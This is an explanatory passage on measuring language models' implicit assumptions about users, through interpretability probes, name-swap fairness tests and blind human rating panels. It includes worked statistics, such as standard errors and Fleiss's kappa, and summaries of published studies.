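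They also traced which neurons (single units of the network) contributed to a guess. One test message came from someone who couldn't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. Strengthening 14 neurons associated with France made the model more likely to describe users like this as French. The decoder's reading changed accordingly, though the decoder had never been trained on such edits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces neurons for other details, such as a user's habit of lifting heavy weights. The paper calls its data "relatively contrived" because each prompt forces the model to state the attribute.

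### Repeating the question with the guess changed

A test could distinguish the information a model encodes about a user from the information that affects its answers. In an invented example, a tenant writes, "I just got off the night shift at the warehouse. My landlord is raising my rent by 15 percent. What can I do?" A probe detects that the model has inferred a low income. The answer recommends a legal aid clinic and explains how to apply for help with the rent. When the tester changes the inferred income to high and resends the message, the answer suggests paying a lawyer to review the lease.

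The tester collects 100 answers for each condition and counts how many suggest free legal help.

| Message and change | Answers suggesting free legal help |
|---|---|
| Without the warehouse sentence | 45 |
| With it, no change inside the model | 71 |
| With it, income guess changed to high | 38 |
| With it, income guess reset to its level without the sentence | 52 |
| With it, random change of the same size as the reset | 69 |

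The warehouse sentence adds 26 answers. Resetting the guess about income removes 19 of them, and a random change of the same size removes only two, so most of the sentence's effect seems to pass through that guess. The difference of 19 has a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reset is more informative than the change to "high" because pushing a model hard toward a high income can alter its answer even if income played no part in the original one. If the reset had left the count at 71, the model's guess about the tenant's income would not have affected this answer, so it wouldn't be an implicit assumption about this tenant. A matched-pair test that swaps the warehouse for an office would show whether that detail affects the answer, but not whether it does so because of income.

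Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on film recommendations. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations, one with hints about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, and one without. Five models each recommended five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed every model's recommendations, while hints that the user was white changed none. The researchers also measured how much the models' internal activity and recommendations differed within each pair. The correlation between these two differences reached 0.87 in the strongest case and was weak where recommendations hardly changed.

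They then weakened the direction v associated with a hint while the model was writing:

h(new) = h − α (v · h) v

Here h is the model's activity and v has length 1. At α = 1, this removes the component along v exactly. In one Qwen model, using α = 5 cut the share of films associated with the race hinted at by up to 13 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a film per list, while a random direction had almost no effect. But α = 5 multiplies the component by 1 − 5, or −4, which reverses the signal rather than just removing it, so the fall may overstate how much the original recommendations depended on that signal.

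Yan and colleagues' design can't separate a guess about the user's race from a response to the subject of the conversation. A conversation about Kwanzaa, for example, may lead to films about Black families because of its subject, and they don't claim that the models had inferred who the user was. Removing the direction for one trait also sometimes affected other traits. In a Mistral model, removing the gender direction reduced gendered recommendations by 17 points and barely affected those linked to race, but in Qwen, recommendations linked to race and age fell together.

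A model can also hold information that has little effect on its output. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that when models judged people's competence, race and gender changed an internal measure but largely left the outputs unchanged. Socioeconomic status affected both. The paper rightly concludes that tests of outputs underestimate the associations inside models. An association that doesn't affect the output on one task is a reason to test other tasks, but it isn't evidence that the model treats anyone unfairly.

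### What a probe can miss

Outside researchers can use probes and interventions only on open models such as Llama and Qwen, and each model needs its own probes.

A probe may fail on conversations unlike the ones it was trained on. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained on messages with planted hints about the user to probes trained on natural conversations. With 1 as a perfect score, the probes trained on planted hints scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the other probes scored 0.70 to 0.72. The labels also differed, because the natural conversations had no known facts about the user and the researchers used the model's own multiple-choice guesses instead. Still, the drop suggests that dashboards trained on role-played users may be less accurate with real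 users.

The method compresses a model's internal activity after a conversation into 128 numbers, then inserts them into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. Training adjusts both steps until the copy makes the same multiple-choice guesses about the user as the original. Editing the 128 numbers changed Llama's guess about a chosen attribute 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for editing the full activity and 13 percent for a random change. Editing the 128 numbers also changed guesses about the other attributes 37 percent of the time. If an edit meant to change the model's guess about a user's income also changes its guess about their education, a different answer can't be attributed to income alone.

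The method learns from guesses the model gives when asked, so it could miss an assumption that affects the model's answers but doesn't appear in those guesses. Choi and colleagues avoid this by learning from the answers instead, though they need questions whose answers reveal the attribute.

Holmov and colleagues also averaged the 128 numbers across conversations to find each model's default user. For all three models, this was a European man with a middle income, no political leaning and good intentions, though confidence was high only for the good intentions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American default in answers about rules and laws, because an average over one collection of conversations isn't the same as what a model assumes about a person when it's told nothing about them, and a weak guess about someone's continent need not determine which country's laws a chatbot cites.

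A probe also detects only what someone trained it to detect. Holmov and colleagues chose 13 attributes, and none would reveal that a model assumes a user has a car. Decoders that take questions in ordinary language are more flexible, though someone still has to think of the question. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained such a decoder to predict a model's behavior from a compressed version of its activity.

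Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A description gets a high reward if the reconstruction is close to the original, so nobody has to decide in advance what it should mention.

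This revealed an assumption few people would have listed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

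In this case, a developer with access to both the model and its training data could trace an assumption about users to a likely source, which was faulty example data rather than social media. The descriptions alone wouldn't have been enough, because they sometimes contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring words and check them by other means, such as changing the prompt.

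## Human review of outputs

Anyone can look for a model's assumptions about people by reading its answers, whereas few people outside its developer can inspect its internal activity. How many assumptions reviewers find depends on which answers they compare.

UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories about animals* (2026) reports a University of Washington finding that female characters are nearly absent from the animal stories that six leading models write. A single story about a brave male bear is unobjectionable, so someone who reviewed the stories one at a time could approve every one. Ten stories in a row about male bears would be enough to raise suspicion, because choosing each bear's sex by coin toss would produce ten males only about once in a thousand tries.

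Reviewers can detect assumptions about a particular speaker by comparing answers to two prompts that differ in one detail, since each answer may look reasonable alone. eWeek's *AI Bias Test* asked chatbots about violence by a spouse and changed only the spouse's gender. The answers to women urged them to get somewhere safe and gave a hotline number. The answers to men were calmer and often began by asking whether the man was safe right now.

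Comparing two answers can't reveal an assumption that both share. If a nurse and a student ask about their rent and both answers assume American law applies, a reviewer will see no difference between them on that point. To find a default assumption, a reviewer needs a set of answers to a question that leaves out the relevant detail, such as the user's country.

### Four people judging inferences

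An output can also be offensive regardless of what other people get, and a reviewer can judge this from that output alone. Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021) reviewed outputs this way in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*. They tested two versions of GPT-2 and COMET, a system that guesses people's traits and wishes and what happens to them next. These models are long obsolete, but few studies have examined so closely how reviewers disagree.

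Each model received a short sentence about a person and wrote something that might follow from it. The sentences combined 71 group labels, such as "Cuban" or "working class", with 102 everyday situations. Most situations, such as holding a cup, implied nothing about the person, but some, such as holding a knife, could prompt a stereotype.

The four researchers reviewed a sample of 1,281 outputs. All four read 255 of them, and one researcher read each of the rest. For each output that made sense, they judged whether it seemed to follow from the person's identity, whether it followed from the situation, how favorable it was, and whether it contained a stereotype they recognized.

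The reviewers judged that about 29 percent of the outputs drew on the person's identity. The share was 39 percent for labels of wealth and class and 33 percent for religions, but only 23 percent for race and 19 percent for gender, the two subjects that most earlier studies had covered. The share of outputs that followed from the label alone and ignored the situation was 38.9 percent for "formerly incarcerated" and zero for "woman", "man", "white" and "American".

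About 28 percent of the outputs contained a stereotype that the reader knew, and 59 percent were negative, but these were often different outputs. Fewer than 10 percent of the outputs about women were stereotyped, while 76 percent were negative. A reviewer who looks only for unpleasant statements is therefore not measuring stereotyping.

Sotnikova and colleagues agreed well on whether an output was plausible and badly on whether it was a stereotype. On the stereotype question, three reviewers gave the same answer for 21.8 percent of the examples, and all four never did. Two reviewers chosen at random agreed 61.2 percent of the time, which sounds better than it is. If two people each called a random 28 percent of outputs stereotyped, they would agree 0.28² + 0.72², or about 60 percent of the time. (Chance agreement would be lower if the researchers counted "maybe" as a separate answer.)

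The 61.2 percent is also hard to reconcile with the zero. When four people don't all agree, at most three of the six possible pairs match, or 50 percent, which happens when they split three to one. The two figures must therefore come from different examples or different ways of counting.

Much of the disagreement among the four reviewers seems to come from what they know. All had advanced degrees; two were white Americans, one was Russian and one was Chinese. When one model continued "A Latin American person has a child" with the person getting pregnant, some reviewers recognized an old American fear of Latin American birth rates, and others had never heard of it. They agreed completely about homeless people and communists, who attract well-known stereotypes. Reviewers of single outputs mostly find the stereotypes they already know, so they could easily approve a polite biography of an ambitious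 financial analyst.

Comparing groups can also mislead, because the same sentence can have different connotations for different groups. In the study's example, a model wrote that a person "is not allowed to have a child" about African American, Asian American and Amish people alike. A comparison of the three would find equal treatment, but the sentence recalls forced sterilization for African Americans and China's one-child policy for Asian Americans.

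### Men with plans, women with feelings

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, submitted 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot and read the resulting stories as a set. The men in the stories had plans, ambitions and futures, while the women had emotions, relationships and people to care for.

A human reader can notice things that software would miss, such as whether a character has a future, which no list of words can define. A reader can also notice patterns that nobody had thought to test for. But a reader who knows which characters are women may see feelings in their stories more readily. If a character sits alone in a kitchen after a phone call, the reader might see grief if the character is a woman and planning if he is a man. A reading is much stronger evidence if a second reader reaches the same conclusion without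 knowing the characters' gender.

The number of stories also limits the reading, which is better evidence about chatbots in general than about any one of them, such as Grok. If each prompt went to one chatbot and the four got equal shares, each wrote 28 stories, perhaps 14 about men and 14 about women. If 9 of the men and 5 of the women had plans, the gap of 29 percentage points would have a standard error of about 18 points, so chance could easily produce it. The same gap across all 112 stories would be more than three standard errors from zero.

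McKenna and Tshuma attribute the pattern to the vast amount of past text the models were trained on. That is plausible, but their audit, like others of finished models, can't show where the pattern came from.

### What reviewers miss and what they add

People can look at skewed training data without noticing the skew. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), a study from Penn State and Oregon State, reports three online experiments with a total of 769 people. Participants looked at training pictures for a prototype that recognizes emotions in faces. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. In another, every face was white. The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated all racial groups equally.

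Most participants reported no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They tended to notice a problem only when the system made mistakes, for example when it read white faces well but Black faces badly. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to see the bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

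The experiments used pictures rather than text, and some participants may have noticed the skew without realizing that it would affect the system. The experiments also split participants among 12 versions of the prototype, or about 64 people per version if the groups were equal. Still, pictures of happy white people beside unhappy Black people show a far cruder pattern than stories in which men have plans and women have feelings. A reviewer who gets twenty stories and a general request to look for bias may well find nothing. Having the reviewer record each character's gender and whether the character has a plan will produce counts of how often men and women have plans.

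Reviewers can also bring their own assumptions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) reports two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated the toxicity of posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or swearing. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The study also found that a popular toxicity detector's scores reflected only some of the participants' views, so replacing reviewers with software doesn't remove the problem.

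In the dialect tests, reviewers can miss a bias they share with the model. If a chatbot answers a tenant coldly because it treats the tenant's dialect as rude, a reviewer who also hears the dialect as rude will think the tone fits. Adding more reviewers with the same bias only makes the result look more certain, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. Similarly, reviewers who overestimate how rational other people are will approve predictions with the same error.

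### Answers to users with different names

In 2024, ChatGPT had access to its user's name in about 15 percent of chats, usually because it had saved the name from an earlier chat. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. They collected 1.1 million real prompts, sorted many of them into 66 tasks such as writing a story, and generated answers for users with different first names.

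One prompt asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. A review that uses only one wording can therefore find or miss a bias by chance.

Some differences are too small for people to find by reading. If the answers to women used simpler language in 52 percent of pairs and the answers to men did in the other 48 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take (2.8/0.04)², or 4,900, pairs by the formula for matched pairs. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o read the pairs.

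Researchers first told GPT-4o which answer had gone to the woman and which to the man, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels, it often called the same pair a harmful stereotype again, contradicting its first judgment. They then hid the labels and asked GPT-4o whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. People who read stories with the names showing might make the same mistake, which is another reason to hide the names.

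Even a blind rater will find some stereotypes that arose by chance. If ChatGPT suggests teaching half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the name, then in a quarter of pairs the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering. In another quarter it is the other way around. The researchers therefore subtract one from the other:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

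In this example the net rate is zero. If women got teaching 60 percent of the time and men 40 percent (invented numbers), the net rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 20 percent, which equals the difference between the two percentages.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1 percent on random chats for every model. At 0.1 percent, someone who read 50 random pairs would have about a 5 percent chance of finding a harmful stereotype. Stories had the highest rates, above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 percent for the other models. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of answers. They also found that, across four models, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large before reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning reduced name stereotypes in ordinary requests, not just in answers to direct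 questions about groups.

All of this depends on whether GPT-4o judges the way people do. To check, the researchers recruited raters online, balanced by gender or race, and gave them samples of about 50 pairs.

| What GPT-4o and people rated | Correlation | Leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% |
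| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer is more technical | 0.67 | 76% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |

How well a model works as a rater can depend on the question. GPT-4o did well on gender but poorly on Hispanic names, where there were so few pairs that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6. The researchers also tried raters from other developers and concluded that these did not agree with people substantially better. On Hispanic names, however, the largest Llama model reached 0.69, while Claude 3 Opus scored zero.

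The 0.86 figure may also overstate GPT-4o's agreement with people. For the gender check, the researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of its ratings, including the extremes, which are easy to rank. Nearly all ordinary pairs have ratings close to zero, where agreement is probably lower. GPT-4o was also overconfident. Given two corrections of the sentence "I are to finish this", it rated one as simpler with 100 percent confidence, while people slightly favored the other.

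### Name tests since 2024

OpenAI still uses a version of the test. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes more than 600 conversations in which the user gives a name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.1, and its score fell within the margins of error for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The test now covers less than the original study did, because it compares only men's and women's names. GPT-4o still rates the answers, but the evidence that its ratings agree with people's comes from answers by much older models. OpenAI chose the prompts because GPT-4o-mini had answered them with a lot of bias, so a newer model could pass them all and still have stereotypes that GPT-4o-mini never had. OpenAI divides the score by ten because the prompts are about ten times as hard as normal use, and that ratio may not hold for a new model.

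Outside OpenAI, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses for *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* from six models that run on a user's own computer. Each response filled a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race, and the models chose less typically male names more often. The preference depended heavily on the sentence, as it did with "5" and "some". But choosing a name for a sentence is a different task from answering a person who has that name.

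A name is also only one clue to who is writing. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing it misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University looked at writing instead and found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women, according to Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026). A test that changes only names would miss this, as it missed the penalty for dialect in hiring. Judging by its title, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the choice of clue can change a test's conclusions.

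### Setting up a review

The claim about plans and feelings is specific enough to test with a small panel. A tester could write 20 story prompts, each with a man's name in one version and a woman's in the other, and have one chatbot answer every version five times, for a total of 200 stories. Software then replaces the names with initials and the pronouns with "they", and someone who won't be rating the stories checks that the grammar is still correct.

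Each assumption needs its own written question about something raters can point to in the text. "Does the main character make a plan that reaches beyond the end of the story?" is a better question than "Is this story sexist?", because raters can answer it from observation without having to draw the conclusion themselves. Two or three sample answers will settle most doubts about what counts. A separate question can cover feelings. After the last story, the raters should guess each character's gender. If they are right much more than half the time, the attempt to hide gender failed, perhaps because the stories often place men in particular settings, such as sheds.

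For pairs of advice, raters see both answers in random order and choose the first, the second or neither. They don't see the messages that produced the answers if those messages reveal the speaker. Some pairs should contain two answers to the same message, to measure how often raters find a difference that can't come from the speaker.

The panel should include people from inside and outside the group in question, because the Penn State experiments suggest that people are more likely to notice a pattern that disparages their own group. If the review concerns a dialect, some raters should speak it. Raters should also differ in politics, and the tester should record their backgrounds before they start. The developer's staff and whoever proposed the assumption should not be raters.

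At least three people should judge each story, working separately. Suppose they answer the question about plans like this (the counts are invented):

| Raters who answered yes | Stories |
|---|---|
| All three | 40 |
| Two | 24 |
| One | 36 |
| None | 100 |

The raters agree completely on 140 of the 200 stories. On each of the other 60, one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees. The average agreement between pairs is therefore 0.70 + 0.30/3, or 80 percent. To see how much of that is chance, count the yes answers: 3 × 40 + 2 × 24 + 36 = 204 out of 600, or 34 percent. Raters who said yes at random 34 percent of the time would agree 0.34² + 0.66², or 55 percent of the time. Fleiss's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

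kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here it is (0.80 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.55. The raters agree well beyond chance but leave plenty to argue about.

Reporting only the 80 percent agreement would be a mistake, because pairs of raters could agree that often even if no two raters ever found a plan in the same story. If 60 of the stories each got a yes from one of their three raters and the other 140 got none, pairs would agree 80 percent of the time. But only 10 percent of the answers would be yes, so chance agreement would be 82 percent and kappa would be −0.11.

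In the first example, a majority found a plan in 64 stories. If 42 of those were among the 100 about men and 22 among the 100 about women, the gap is 20 points, with a standard error of about 6 if we treat the stories as independent.

Careless mistakes by blind raters tend to hide a gap rather than create one. If 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women really had plans, and each story's final verdict had a one in ten chance of being wrong, the review would show 58 and 42 percent. A low kappa is therefore a good reason to distrust a review that showed no gap, but not to dismiss a gap that blind raters found.

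Before settling a disagreement, the tester should ask the raters to write down the reasons for their answers. If they interpreted the question differently from one another, the tester should reword the question and try it on new stories, because raters would remember the argument about the old ones. If one rater recognized a stereotype that the others had never heard of, outvoting that rater would discard the panel's most useful finding. The others should hear the explanation and then rate new stories. If raters understand the question and know the same facts but still disagree, for example about whether a blunt reply is disrespectful, the tester should report how each group of raters voted instead of an average that may describe none of them.

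A panel can't read thousands of stories, so a larger review will need a model to rate them. The panel's answers can serve as the standard for checking that model, much as people's ratings did for the scores that models gave their own assumptions about users. The tester should compare the model's answers with the panel's separately for each question, on randomly picked stories as well as obvious cases, and repeat the comparison whenever the reviewed chatbot changes.
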